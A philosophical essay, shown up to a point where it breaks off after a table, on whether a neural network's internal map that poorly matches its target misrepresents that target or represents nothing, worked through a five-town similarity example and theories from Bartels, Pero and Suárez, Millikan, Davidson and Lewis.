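# Graded structural similarity and the boundary between a wrong internal map and no map

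## Internal maps, their targets and how a match is measured

A structural representation stands for something by sharing its pattern of relations. For example, the distances between marks on a road map are proportional to the distances between the towns they stand for, so a traveller can measure the map to estimate how far apart two towns are, even though the marks have little else in common with the towns.

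Philosophers and cognitive scientists have extended this idea from paper maps to brain states, and it now appears in research on artificial neural networks as well. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the best-known biological example. A rat's hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire most strongly when the rat is in one location. Cells for adjacent places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Artiga (2026) lists ten authors or pairs of authors who have defended some version of this kind of structural account, and cites the philosopher Piccinini's 2018 remark about "an emerging consensus" in favour of such accounts.

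Internal states rarely match the world perfectly. When the match is bad enough, the states may represent the domain wrongly, or they may not represent it at all, in which case the partial resemblance is irrelevant. Which description is correct affects what an investigator should expect. If a network gives bad directions because its internal map has one town in the wrong place, its other errors should involve that town too, in ways the map makes predictable. Without a map, the one mistake would not support such predictions.

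### Vehicles, targets and assignments

These terms come from the philosophy of mind. A *vehicle* is the internal state, or set of states, that represents something. The *target* is the domain, or part of a domain, that the vehicle is supposed to represent. For the road map, the ink is the vehicle and the country is the target. An *internal map* is a set of internal states whose relations to one another are claimed, rightly or wrongly, to mirror relations in a target.

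To check whether relations match, we first have to pair the internal states with items in the target. This pairing is the *assignment*. If five lights on a string are paired from left to right with five houses in a row, every two neighbouring houses have neighbouring lights. If they are paired haphazardly, most of that agreement disappears, even though the lights and houses haven't moved. Structural similarity is therefore always relative to an assignment. It is the degree to which, under a given assignment, relations among the internal states preserve the relations among the target items.

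A layer of *n* units in an artificial neural network produces *n* numbers for each input, which are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. The distance between the points for two inputs measures how differently the layer responds to them.

Researchers have compared such distances with many different things outside the network. In a 2021 study that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues compared them with distances between colours. They gave three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) prompts containing colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and recorded the activations. They then tested whether words with nearby activations name colours that are also near each other in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system for perceived colour. The correspondence was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found something similar for time in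 the models Llama-2 and Pythia. Along certain dimensions of the activation space, the activity for an event falls between that for earlier events and that for later ones.

In both cases, the map and its target share at most a pattern of relations. The relations themselves differ, since distance in activation space is not a difference in hue and position along a dimension is not a date.

### Mappings that preserve relations

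Swoyer (1991), in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, aimed to give a general and precise account of this pattern. He argued that a number of apparently unrelated kinds of representation, including several sorts of mental representation, are all cases of one relation. On his account, the shared structure matters because it lets a person reason about the representation directly and apply the conclusions to the thing it represents, which he calls "surrogative reasoning". For example, because a map preserves the relations between towns, someone who sees on it that B lies between A and C can conclude that the town of B lies between the other two without going there to check.

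Logicians make "structure" exact by reducing each side of the comparison to a set of items and a set of relations, treating each relation as a list of the items it holds between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out that it then makes no difference whether the items are desks or planets, or whether the relation is motherhood or standing to the left of something.

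An *isomorphism* between two such structures pairs their items one to one, leaves none unpaired on either side, and preserves every relation in both directions. If houses are paired with lights, for example, two houses are neighbours if and only if their lights are. Structures with an isomorphism between them are relationally identical.

Most useful representations would fail it, and defenders of structural accounts have proposed substitutes, including Swoyer's own kind of mapping. The most discussed is *homomorphism*. In the textbook definition, every target item gets one internal state, and whenever a relation holds among target items, the corresponding relation holds among their states. The converse need not be true, and two target items may share a state. Pero and Suárez (2015), in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, call a mapping complete if every relation in the target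 has a counterpart in the representation, and faithful if every relation in the representation has a counterpart in the target. A relation that holds in the target but is missing from the internal map is an *omitted relation*, which is a failure of completeness. A relation that the map contains but the target lacks is an *invented relation*, which is a failure of faithfulness.

The lights and houses show the difference. Two lights count as neighbours if a single stretch of wire joins them. If we bend the string into a ring and wire the last light to the first, all the neighbouring houses still have neighbouring lights, but the lights for the two end houses become neighbours too. This relation is invented, but the mapping from houses to lights is still a homomorphism. If we instead keep the string open and cut the wire between the third and fourth lights, a relation is missing and the mapping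 is no longer a homomorphism.

Writers in this literature use "homomorphism" in different senses. In *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, Bartels (2006) based his account on homomorphism, but he required faithfulness as well as completeness, and he required every element of the representation to correspond to something in the target. Pero and Suárez object that this is a considerably stronger condition than the textbook one.

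### What room there is for error

Anything that can represent can also represent wrongly. J. J. Thomson's model gets some things about atoms wrong, but it is still a model of the atom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any theory of scientific representation must count an inaccurate representation as a misrepresentation rather than a non-representation.

Simple structural theories do not allow a representation to be wrong about its target. Suppose a set of states represents a target only if it is isomorphic to the target. A map of a country that contains a mistake is not isomorphic to the country, so it does not represent the country and cannot be mistaken about it. Pero and Suárez attribute the problem to using the same matching of relations to determine both whether something is a representation and whether it is accurate. A theory that uses similarity for both purposes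 must explain how a representation can be wrong.

Weaker mappings allow some mismatch between a model and its target, but less than one might hope. Under the textbook definition of homomorphism, a model may include relations that its target lacks but may not omit any that its target has. Pero and Suárez think that this is still too strict for science, because most if not all scientific models leave things out. Their example is the billiard ball model, which treats a gas as a crowd of small elastic balls. The model has properties that gas molecules lack, such as being hard and shiny. It also leaves out properties of the gas, since nothing in it corresponds to free expansion.

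Another proposal, the partial-structures approach, can leave undefined whether a relation holds between certain items. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this accounts for omissions, but it is unclear how it accounts for distortions. Each looser standard therefore accommodates one kind of error more easily than the other.

Replacing yes-or-no mappings with a similarity score does not solve the problem on its own. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, remark that structural similarity is easy to treat as a matter of degree. However, a theory on which the states must resemble the target "to the relevant degree" still has to specify that degree. If representing a target requires the same degree of similarity as representing it accurately, inaccurate maps again fail to count as representations. The theory would have to set a different degree for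 each, or use something other than similarity to determine either whether a state represents or whether it is accurate.

### Five towns on a road

In a small example, five towns, A, B, C, D and E, lie in that order along a straight road, one unit apart. A network has five internal states, and an investigator assigns one to each town. The states also lie one unit apart along a line in activation space, but the states for D and E are swapped, so the order is A, B, C, E, D.

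Four pairs of towns are neighbours on the road: A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E. The internal map also has four neighbouring pairs: A–B, B–C, C–E and E–D. Three of the road's four pairs survive, C–D is omitted and C–E is invented. The mapping is therefore neither complete nor faithful, and it is neither a homomorphism nor an isomorphism. A yes-or-no test for either cannot distinguish this map from one that scrambled all five towns.

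A graded score uses more of the information. Five towns make ten pairs, and each pair has one distance on the road and another on the internal map. Both lists of distances have a mean of 20 ÷ 10 = 2. The table shows each distance minus this mean and, for each pair, the product of the two differences.

| Pair | Distance on the road | Distance on the map | Road distance minus 2 | Map distance minus 2 | Product |
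|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| A–C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A–D | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A–E | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B–D | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B–E | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C–D | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C–E | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D–E | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The correlation coefficient is the sum of the products divided by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1. That term is the square root of the sum of squares in the fourth column times the sum of squares in the fifth. Both sums of squares come to 10, so

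*r* = 7 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.7.

A map in the right order would score 1. Representational Similarity Analysis, a common tool for studying brains and neural networks, applies the same principle by comparing the pattern of pairwise differences among a set of internal states with the pattern among items in another domain. The two spaces need not have the same number of dimensions, because the comparison uses only these differences.

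The score ignores scale and reflection, so a map with every distance doubled would still get 0.7, as would a mirror image. It also spreads a local error across many distances. Exchanging two adjacent towns reverses only one of the road's neighbouring pairs but makes six of the ten distances wrong, each by one unit.

The score also doesn't determine how many neighbouring pairs survive. If the internal map had swapped C and D instead, giving the order A, B, D, C, E, six distances would again be off by one unit and the correlation would again be 0.7, but only two of the road's four neighbouring pairs, A–B and C–D, would remain. Whether 0.7 is impressive also depends in part on the correlations that random pairings of the same towns would produce.

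A map can leave out a neighbour relation without replacing it, as the cut string of lights does, but it cannot leave out a distance, because any two points in a space are some distance apart. The towns C and D are one unit apart on the road and two units apart on the internal map, so the map replaces the relation "one unit apart" with "two units apart". Pero and Suárez use the term "simulation" for cases where a model drops one relation and adds another for the same elements. Every wrong distance in the table is an example. So if a network's activation states represent distances along the road at all, a poor distance score means that they represent some of them falsely rather than omitting them.

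### Three verdicts on a poor match

The whole dispute is over whether the "if" condition in the previous sentence holds. The calculation compares two sets of points and gives the same score whatever the connection between the sets. A score of 0.7 is therefore compatible with at least three verdicts.

The five states may represent this road but represent it wrongly. This would be *misrepresentation*, which means representing a target as being some way it is not. Anyone who reasoned from the internal map would wrongly conclude that C is nearer to E than to D, but correctly conclude that A is two units from C. But whether the map counts as wrong depends on which state is assigned to which place. If the states assigned to D and E were swapped, the same five states would match the road perfectly, without any change in the network. Anyone who calls the map wrong therefore assumes that something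 ties the state assigned to D to that place. The score cannot establish that tie, because the investigator had to choose an assignment before computing the score.

The states may instead accurately represent something other than the road. Suppose a bus stops at A, B and C, goes on to E and then doubles back to D. If we count distance in stops, the internal map fits the bus route with a correlation of 1. The investigator would then have made the mistake, by comparing the map with the road instead of the bus route. Pero and Suárez describe a related error in science, which they call mistargetting, where a person takes a model of one system for a model of another. Structure alone is a poor guard against this error, because different systems often share a structure. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a pendulum has the same mathematical structure as an electric circuit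 with a condenser and a solenoid.

The third possibility is *absent representation*, in which the states do not represent the road at all, even wrongly. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has no causal connection with him, and Putnam denied that the trail depicts him. If the five states are like this trail, the correlation of 0.7 still holds, but the position of E before D is not an error, just as a misplaced ear in the trail would not be. Putnam's case also shows that representation can be absent even when the match is good, since the trail would not depict Churchill even if the likeness were excellent.

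Misrepresentation and absent representation are the hardest pair to separate, because a low score seems to be evidence for both. A worse match means a bigger mistake, if there is a mistake, but it also makes it less plausible that the states had anything to do with the road. Philosophers have responded in four ways. The first is to say that something other than similarity fixes the target. In Bartels's version, an intention or a causal mechanism picks out the road, and the states can then misrepresent it by failing to match. The second is to require a minimum similarity for representation, so that states misrepresent the road if they score between that minimum and a perfect match, and don't represent it at all if they score lower. The third, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski develop, is to require that similarity explain success, so that the states represent the road only if how well the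 system performs some task depends on how closely they match it. The fourth is to replace the sharp boundary with degrees of representation, so that states with a score of 0.7 represent the road to a lesser extent than states with a score of 1.

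## The view that something other than similarity fixes the target

We cannot judge how accurate a map is until we know what it is a map of. Suppose a host sketches the neighbourhood from memory for a guest and puts nearly every street in the wrong place. The sketch may happen to fit part of another city quite well. It is still a map of the host's neighbourhood, because that is what the host was drawing, and it is a very bad one. With one more street in the wrong place, it would be a worse map of the same neighbourhood.

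The sketch suggests a general argument that no mismatch is too large for something to count as a representation of its target. A representation can be accurate or inaccurate only relative to a target, so something other than accuracy must first settle what the target is. Once the target is settled, a low similarity score means only that the representation is a bad one. The philosopher Robert Cummins separated a representation's content from its target for much the same reason.

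Scientific models give the argument some support. The billiard ball model implies that a gas's viscosity depends on the size and shape of its container. Experiments show that, for a given gas, viscosity depends only on density and temperature. Pero and Suárez treat this mismatch as a misrepresentation of gases, not as a sign that the model was about something else.

The argument leaves open what fixes the target. The host's intention fixes the target of the sketch, but nobody meant anything by a network's internal states, so a defender of the view has to find something else that could fix their target.

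### Possible targets and actual targets

In Bartels's account, a representation's possible targets are all the structures that match it under his strong version of homomorphism. What he calls a "representational mechanism" then determines which of them is the actual target. This mechanism may consist of someone's intentions and purposes, or of causal relations that hold regardless of what anyone intends.

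The mechanism can also pick something that is not among the possible targets, which is how Bartels allows for error. The representation is correct if it matches the structure the mechanism picks, and otherwise it misrepresents that structure.

Pero and Suárez illustrate the account with a representation, M, and four other structures, T1 to T4. Only T1 and T2 match M. If the mechanism picks T3 as the target, M misrepresents T3 but does not represent T4 at all, even if T3 and T4 match M equally badly. The table lists the possible verdicts.

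| | The mechanism picks it | The mechanism does not pick it |
|---|---|---|
| It matches M (T1 or T2) | M represents it correctly | It is only a possible target |
| It does not match M (T3 or T4) | M misrepresents it | M does not represent it |

The mechanism has to do more than pick a domain. Bartels's definition requires only that some pairing of items with states preserves the relations, and the five states from the earlier example match the road perfectly once towns D and E exchange states. That map would therefore be correct if the mechanism picked only the road and did not also tie each state to a particular town.

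### How much work is left for similarity

Pero and Suárez object that the mechanism alone determines whether M represents something. In the table, this depends only on the column. T2 matches M without being its target, so a match is not sufficient for representation. T3 is M's target without matching it, so a match is not necessary either. Until the mechanism has picked a target, nothing distinguishes T3 from T4. They conclude that Bartels's theory has become close to accounts on which a model represents a target because people use it to learn about that target.

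They add a second objection, based on Suárez's 2003 distinction between mistargetting and inaccuracy, in which a model has the right target but gets some of its features wrong. Bartels can't always explain mistargetting as the choice of a target that doesn't match. Suppose the mechanism picked T1, but somebody mistakenly takes M to be about T2. If both match M, no structural fact reveals the mistake, and the match between M and T2 may even have caused it.

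These objections seriously weaken the claim that Bartels's theory is a structural theory of representation, but not the claim that no mismatch is too large, since they leave the mechanism alone to fix the target. Pero and Suárez accept that structural comparison can be useful for judging accuracy once the target is settled. Compatibly with this, Ghins argues in *The structural view of representation* that a transfer of structure from the target is necessary, though not sufficient, for a representation to succeed, which leaves room for representations that fail.

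The argument from the host's sketch shows that similarity cannot select the target, but it leaves open whether similarity is a further requirement for representation. Even if the host's intention makes the neighbourhood the target, the sketch might still have to resemble the neighbourhood a little to represent it. Poznic keeps a condition like this, requiring a vehicle to be similar to its target in relevant respects and to a specific degree.

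### Which mappings allow which errors

Bartels also tried to allow for inaccuracy by loosening the mapping. Pero and Suárez tested each version against omitted relations, which they call abstraction, and invented relations, which they call pretence.

Their proof takes only a few steps. Let R be a relation between items *x* and *y* in the target, let R′ be its counterpart in the representation, and let *f* assign a state to each item. The two conditions from the previous section are then:

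- Completeness: for all *x* and *y*, if R(*x*, *y*), then R′(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)).
- Faithfulness: for all *x* and *y*, if R′(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)), then R(*x*, *y*).

An "if … then" statement of this kind is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A single omitted relation therefore makes the first statement false, and a single invented relation makes the second false. A mapping required to meet the first condition cannot omit any relations, and one required to meet the second cannot invent any.

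Bartels's weaker form of faithfulness helps a little. Two target items may share a state, so a single relation in the map can stand for several pairs of items. The weaker condition requires the relation to hold for at least one of those pairs. Suppose towns C and E share a state, and that state is a neighbour of B's state. The map then represents B as a neighbour of both C and E. B is actually a neighbour of C but not of E, so the map is partly wrong but still meets the weaker condition. If every town had its own state, each relation in the map would stand for only one pair, and the weaker condition would be as strict as the original.

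| Type of mapping | Allows omitted relations | Allows invented relations |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook homomorphism | No | Yes |
| Bartels's mapping | No | No |
| Bartels's mapping with weaker faithfulness | No | Yes, if items share a state |
| Isomorphism | No | No |
| Isomorphism with weaker faithfulness | No | No |

Bartels also considered weakening completeness, so that some or even all of the target's relations could be missing from the representation. Pero and Suárez reply that the weakened version is no longer a condition, because it rules nothing out. Bartels says that as fewer relations carry over, the representation becomes poorer, until "in an extreme case, no content will be left".

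No mapping in the table allows omissions, so none can accommodate the most common kind of inaccuracy in science. Bartels could answer that they don't need to, because the mechanism can pick a target that fails to match in any number of ways. But that would make the loosened mappings unnecessary for explaining error. They don't measure error either, since a map missing one relation and a map missing every relation both fail completeness. We need something like the similarity score to determine which is worse.

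### What could pick the target in a network

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that scientific representation depends on factors such as a user's intentions and purposes. A network's internal states have no user in this sense. People who type questions into a language model do not read its activations, and the engineers who trained it chose a task for the whole network, usually without deciding what any particular state should stand for. If something else fixes the target of these states, the main candidates are causal links, the label a researcher gives the states, and a function the states acquired in training.

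In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about research on the internal workings of neural networks, the philosopher Steve Petersen explains to the alignment researcher John Wentworth why causal theories of representation had difficulty accounting for mistakes. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske first proposed, roughly, that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Suppose someone sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse. The state that occurs in response to horses also occurs in response to cows at night, so it carries information about "a horse, or a cow at night". The animal outside fits that description, so on this theory, the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

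An internal map is less exposed to the disjunction problem than a horse detector is. Suppose the network receives the names of towns as input. The state for D is the state that occurs when the network receives D's name, and the name is linked to the town through the people who use it. Neither link depends on where the state lies, so it can lie in the wrong place and still be the state for D, which is what a mistaken map requires.

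Such links are too common, because every network that responds differently to different names has them, whether or not it has learned anything about the towns. They also don't determine which relation the map is supposed to mirror. The town linked to D's name has a population and a climate as well as a location, and the link doesn't make distances between the network's internal states stand for distances along the road.

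Names without bearers are a further problem. Petersen points out that people can think about Santa Claus, although no Santa Claus exists for their thoughts to carry information about. A reader commenting on the dialogue replies that beliefs about Santa Claus carry information about a cultural tradition. This supplies a target but changes what counts as an error. If a network's map included a fictional town, the town's position on the map would be right or wrong according to the stories.

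**The researcher's label.** An investigator who assigns the five states to the five towns chooses a target and a pairing, but another investigator can choose differently. One who compares the states with the road finds an error at D, while one who compares them with the bus route finds none. Petersen makes a similar point about an image classifier that mistakes a raccoon for a cat. People can call this a mistake because their standard is that the classifier should pick out real cats. He compares a language model's false statements with a false sentence in Wikipedia, which misrepresents the world only through its readers.

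For a scientific model this dependence on people is harmless, because the scientist who chooses the target also uses the model. But a network doesn't use the investigator's label in its processing, so the label cannot explain anything the network does. Another reader of the dialogue argues that research on networks doesn't need one correct meaning for each component, only a label that lets people predict what the component does. This may be a sensible way to run a research programme, but we could no longer distinguish a wrong map from no map, because D's position would be an error only relative to a label that somebody could replace.

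**A function acquired in training.** The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan offers a standard that does not depend on an observer. Hearts exist today because ancestral hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function because the noise doesn't help explain why they exist. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, so it is malfunctioning. On Millikan's approach, misrepresentation is one kind of malfunction.

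Wentworth applies the idea to neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on a task. If training shaped an activation pattern to occur exactly when horses are present, then the pattern represents horses, even if it sometimes occurs in response to cows. To find out what a state represents, researchers would have to study both what training selected for and what the state does now. Wentworth does not fully endorse the theory, but he argues that it at least addresses misrepresentation, whereas methods that look only for correlations in a trained network do not.

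The theory also applies to maps. Suppose that training preserved an arrangement of states because the distances between them helped the network answer questions about distances along the road. The arrangement then has the function of mirroring the road, and D's position is an error by that standard. Now suppose that later damage scrambles the states until no trace of the road remains. The arrangement keeps its function, as the stopped heart does, so it still represents the road but gets nearly everything about it wrong. Of the three candidates, only function both provides a standard internal to the network's history and explains why a very bad match could still be a map.

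### Whether training history settles enough

Selection may not determine the function precisely enough. A reader of the dialogue asks us to suppose that no ancestor of ours ever saw a cow at night, so that responding to cows at night was never selected against. The reader adds that the response to this cow was favoured as much as the response to any particular horse, since each is a side effect of responses that were useful in the past. Past selection therefore doesn't determine whether we have a faulty horse detector or a working detector of horses and of cows at night.

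The same problem arises for the five towns. The road and the bus route have the same distances between A, B and C, and differ only where D and E are involved. If training included only questions about A, B and C, mirroring either one would have helped equally. Nothing in the training history would make the road the target instead of the bus route, so nothing would make the order E, D an error. Training that included questions about D and E could separate the two, but other domains might still match the road on every question used.

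It is also unclear what training selects. Another comment points out that a network could recognise objects perfectly without a horse detector. It could instead combine many components that each respond to an odd mixture, such as a horse, a night cow, a submarine or a tarantula's back leg. This is a good reason not to assume that each unit has its own function. It matters less for internal maps, because a map is a pattern across many units and inputs, and training may preserve the pattern without favouring any single unit. But somebody would have to show that training preserved the pattern and not some other feature of the same states.

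*What does it mean to represent?* (2022) objects to any theory that makes representation depend on history. It uses the example of a neuron that responds to flies, arguing that the neuron's past relation to flies has no causal effect now and so isn't needed to explain behaviour. The paper also argues that only an outside observer could grasp this history. The observer would need representations of the neuron, the flies and their past relations, and those representations would need an observer in turn.

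The regress is the weaker part of this objection. Hearts had the function of pumping blood before anyone understood it, so the historical facts can hold without an observer. The point about causation is harder to dismiss. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network, the two networks would give the same wrong answers about D and E. On this view, though, only the trained one would misrepresent the road, because only it has a history of selection. Defenders can reply that a function is supposed to explain how an arrangement came to exist, not its present effects. But then calling the arrangement a wrong map doesn't help explain what the network does next.

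One reader explains error without appealing to history. If a horse response to a cow leads someone to predict confidently that a torch will reveal a horse, the prediction fails and the response was mistaken. If the person instead predicts a 50 per cent chance of either animal, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate account of what the response means. The reader also wants to be able to say that people are wrong when they take a comet for a star, even if the difference never mattered to anyone's survival. On this view, error depends on the consequences of using a state, and the state's target is not settled beforehand.

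### The untrained network

Untrained networks are the most direct challenge to the claim that no mismatch is too large. Suppose engineers build a network that they intend to train on the distances between cities, and set its weights at random. It already produces a different state for each city's name, but the distances between these states have nothing to do with geography, whatever similarity score they happen to get.

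If the engineers' intention fixes the target, the random states represent the cities. The same is true if causal links or a researcher's label fixes it, because both can be in place before training starts. The network then misrepresents the location of nearly every city it was meant to learn. Defenders of a theory that sets no limit on mismatch cannot avoid this result by appealing to how bad the match is.

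The result is hard to accept, because another run of the random number generator would have put the states somewhere else, and no fact about any city would have affected where. The network resembles Putnam's ant in a case where somebody plans to teach the ant to draw Churchill. An important difference from the host's sketch is that the engineers' intention did not guide the random weights the way the host's intention guided the pen. Intending a thing to represent something later does not seem to make it represent that thing now.

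On Millikan's account, a heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did. The states of an untrained network have no such history. Training has not yet preserved them for any effect they had, so they have no function to mirror the cities and cannot malfunction. Representation is therefore absent whatever the similarity score, even if the states happened to match the cities perfectly before training.

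The reply requires functions to come from past selection. The reader who raised the problem of the cow at night suggested using future selection instead. If the response to the cow will be selected against, perhaps because a friend points out the animal's horns, then it was a malfunction. That would settle some cases that past selection leaves open. But an untrained network's states will soon be selected on exactly the questions its designers have in mind. If future selection can confer a function, the network already has one before training, and the objection applies again.

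Relying on past selection also limits this view, because it requires a useful match at some point in the map's history. Hearts could not have acquired the function of pumping blood if no heart had ever pumped any. Likewise, an arrangement of states cannot acquire the function of mirroring the road unless some earlier version mirrored it well enough to improve the network's answers. The claim that no mismatch is too large is therefore true only of the map's present state.

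This also makes the start of representation hard to locate. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and the first improvements may have nothing to do with geography. A language model might first learn that commas often follow the names of cities. Its errors would fall, but no arrangement of internal states would yet have survived training because it mirrored the map. To find when this changes, researchers would have to compare versions of the network saved during training and see when the positions of those states began to improve its answers.

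On Millikan's account, a network that trains on city distances for months without ever doing better than guessing has no map of the cities, because no match ever helped it. Its engineers may still describe it as having a hopeless map. A further comment on the dialogue reaches the same verdict as Millikan's account by requiring both a correspondence with the target, which can be loose, and an optimization process that caused it. This excludes coincidental matches, which optimization did not cause, and training that produced no match.

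The two theories disagree about the map that damage scrambled after training. On Millikan's account, it still represents the road because it once had a useful match. On the reader's proposal, a representation must have enough correct elements to be about its target. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse is still right that something is there and that it looks like a horse. A completely scrambled map may have no correct elements left, in which case it would not represent the road.

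## The view that representing needs a minimum of similarity

If a completely scrambled map fails to represent the road because nothing in it is correct, then a map must be correct in some respects to be wrong in others. Poznic (2016) defends a condition of this kind in *Representation and Similarity*, arguing that a scientific model represents its target only if the two are similar in relevant respects and to a specific degree.

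On the threshold view, a minimum of similarity is necessary for representation but not sufficient. Something else, such as an intention, a causal link or a function, must also connect the vehicle to its target. The threshold view therefore differs from the view in the previous section only when the similarity falls below the minimum. It treats such cases as having no representation rather than as very bad maps.

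### Two arguments that similarity is unnecessary

Suárez argued in 2003 that representation doesn't require similarity, and Poznic replies to two of his arguments. Suárez's book *Inference and Representation* explains representation through the inferences that people draw from models.

One objection concerns quantities. Suárez allows that a similarity theory can explain why a model of motion on a frictionless plane still represents real motion, since the two share many properties. But he argues that most inaccuracy in science is numerical. Newtonian mechanics without relativistic corrections gives the planets the right kinds of properties but gets some of the values slightly wrong. Calling the model "similar" to the solar system does not indicate how far its predictions diverge from the observations.

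Poznic answers that similarity comes in degrees, which makes it well suited to measuring the divergence. Suppose a woman is 1.81523 metres tall. "1.80 metres" is accurate enough if only the first two digits have to be right. If three digits have to be right, the answer is 1.82, so 1.80 is wrong, though less wrong than 1.90. Scientists likewise set the margin of error around a predicted value according to what they need the prediction for. Poznic admits that this involves a value judgement, so the reply isn't available to anyone who wants to reduce representation to facts independent of people's purposes.

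The same method works for the map of five towns in which the states for D and E are swapped. Six of its ten distances are wrong, each by one unit. All ten are accurate enough with a margin of one unit, but only four are with a margin of half a unit.

A margin of error answers Suárez's question about how far off a model is, but it doesn't supply a minimum for representation. It separates models that are accurate enough for some purpose from models that aren't. If the same margin were the minimum, Newtonian mechanics would stop representing the planets whenever an astronomer needed more precision than it could provide. The minimum has to be looser than the margins scientists use to judge accuracy, and their measurements give no obvious way to find it. In *Thin versus thick accounts of scientific representation*, Poznic (2018) argues for starting with what an adequate representation is, rather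 than what a representation is as such. That may explain why he looks to margins of error, but inadequate representations still need a separate account.

Suárez also argues that any two things share infinitely many properties if we allow properties of every kind. Everything is then similar to everything, so similarity is necessary for representation only in a trivial sense. A similarity theorist can reply that only relevant similarities count. But if the relevant respects are just those in which the vehicle represents the target, the theory is circular. Poznic thinks the theory needs no general criterion of relevance, because scientists have a research question before they start modelling, and that question determines which properties matter.

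Suárez also offers counterexamples. Picasso's *Guernica* has no obvious relevant similarity to anything it represents, and the ink marks of an equation are nothing like the phenomenon the equation describes. Poznic sets the painting aside because his thesis covers only science. He adds that words represent too, and hardly anyone thinks the word "cats" resembles cats. Scientists use the equation to specify a mathematical structure, and this structure, unlike the ink, may well be similar to the phenomenon.

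In a neural network, the state that occurs when the network receives D's name may stand for D as a word does, wherever that state lies in activation space. A low score therefore can't show that the states represent nothing, and shows at most that their arrangement doesn't represent the layout of the road. The threshold view is more plausible when restricted to what the arrangement represents, because an internal map is supposed to represent through its arrangement.

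Astobiza gives a related reason for not extending Suárez's conclusions to brains. In Suárez's account, structural similarity plays no necessary explanatory role, so Astobiza thinks the account can't capture the representations that neuroscientists measure and manipulate. These include retinotopic maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the retina. This argument supports giving similarity some role in internal maps, but it doesn't establish how much similarity they need.

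Poznic's treatment of relevance is harder to apply to a network, which has no research question of its own and whose states can prompt different questions from different investigators.

### False beliefs and their subject

In his 1975 essay "Thought and Talk", published in Portuguese as *Pensamento e fala* (2013), the philosopher Donald Davidson offered a reason why a poor match alone should make a vehicle lose its target. On his account, what a belief is about depends on its place among other beliefs. Someone who wonders whether a gun is loaded must already believe that a gun is a weapon, that it is a fairly lasting physical object and endless other things, although no particular list is required.

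Davidson asks how clear it is that some people in antiquity believed the earth was flat. Our earth is part of the solar system, which we identify partly as a group of large, cool, solid bodies circling a huge, hot star. He asks whether someone who believes none of this is certainly thinking about the earth. He doesn't answer, because he only wants to make us less confident that they are. A single false belief need not make it unclear what a person's other beliefs are about. But the more a person gets right about something, the clearer it is that their remaining errors are about that thing, and if they make too many errors, it becomes unclear what they are thinking about.

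Davidson's example is less persuasive than his principle. Someone who thought the earth was flat and knew nothing of the solar system could still believe correctly that the earth was under their feet and that crops grew in it. Those beliefs seem enough for the person to be thinking about the earth. Davidson can accept this, since he requires only a background of true beliefs and doesn't say that it must include astronomy. He also holds that some disagreements harm understanding more than others, and that disagreement about theory does less harm than disagreement about what is evident to both people. His principle therefore requires a minimum of true belief but doesn't set it as a number.

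Much of the argument depends on how we interpret speech. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence as true depends on what they mean by it and what they believe. An interpreter who knows neither has to hold one fixed to work out the other, so Davidson has the interpreter assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true. As *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains, he also requires the interpreter to attribute beliefs that make the speaker rational and consistent.

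Davidson's appeal to rationality doesn't apply to distances in activation space, which are neither rational nor irrational. He would not have extended his argument to them, because the main thesis of his essay is that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of others, and a rat with place cells doesn't. But his claim that a state's position in a pattern determines what it is about could carry over. If it holds for internal maps, a badly scrambled pattern could fail to be about anything.

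### Near enough to deserve the name

The philosopher David Lewis worked out in detail how a pattern can pick out its own subject. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical*, he imagines a detective who tells a story about three people called X, Y and Z. If we learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, then these three "realize" it. Lewis treated scientific terms the same way. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he argues that there is a general method for defining the new terms a theory introduces. In *Naming the Colours*, his example is entropy. Thermodynamics implies that some quantity does everything entropy is supposed to do, "or near enough", and we stipulate that "entropy" names this quantity.

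The words "near enough" allow for error. If a theory is wrong about a few of the things entropy does, some quantity may still come close to fitting it. The word "entropy" then names that quantity, and the theory is partly wrong about it. If no quantity comes close, the word names nothing.

We can treat the five-town map as a small theory of this kind. It implies that five places lie in a line, one unit apart. The towns on the road realize it perfectly, even though the states for D and E are swapped, because the theory doesn't specify which place is which. Five evenly spaced lamp posts realize it too. On this reading, the map fits far too many things and can't be wrong about the order of D and E.

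Scientific theories avoid this problem by relating their new terms to words people already understand. In a network, the links between names and states might serve the same purpose. Suppose we count each of the five links and each of the ten distances as one claim, and compare two ways of pairing states with towns.

| Pairing | Links that hold | Distances that are right | Total out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
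| Each state stands for the town whose name produces it | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| The states for D and E trade towns | 3 | 10 | 13 |

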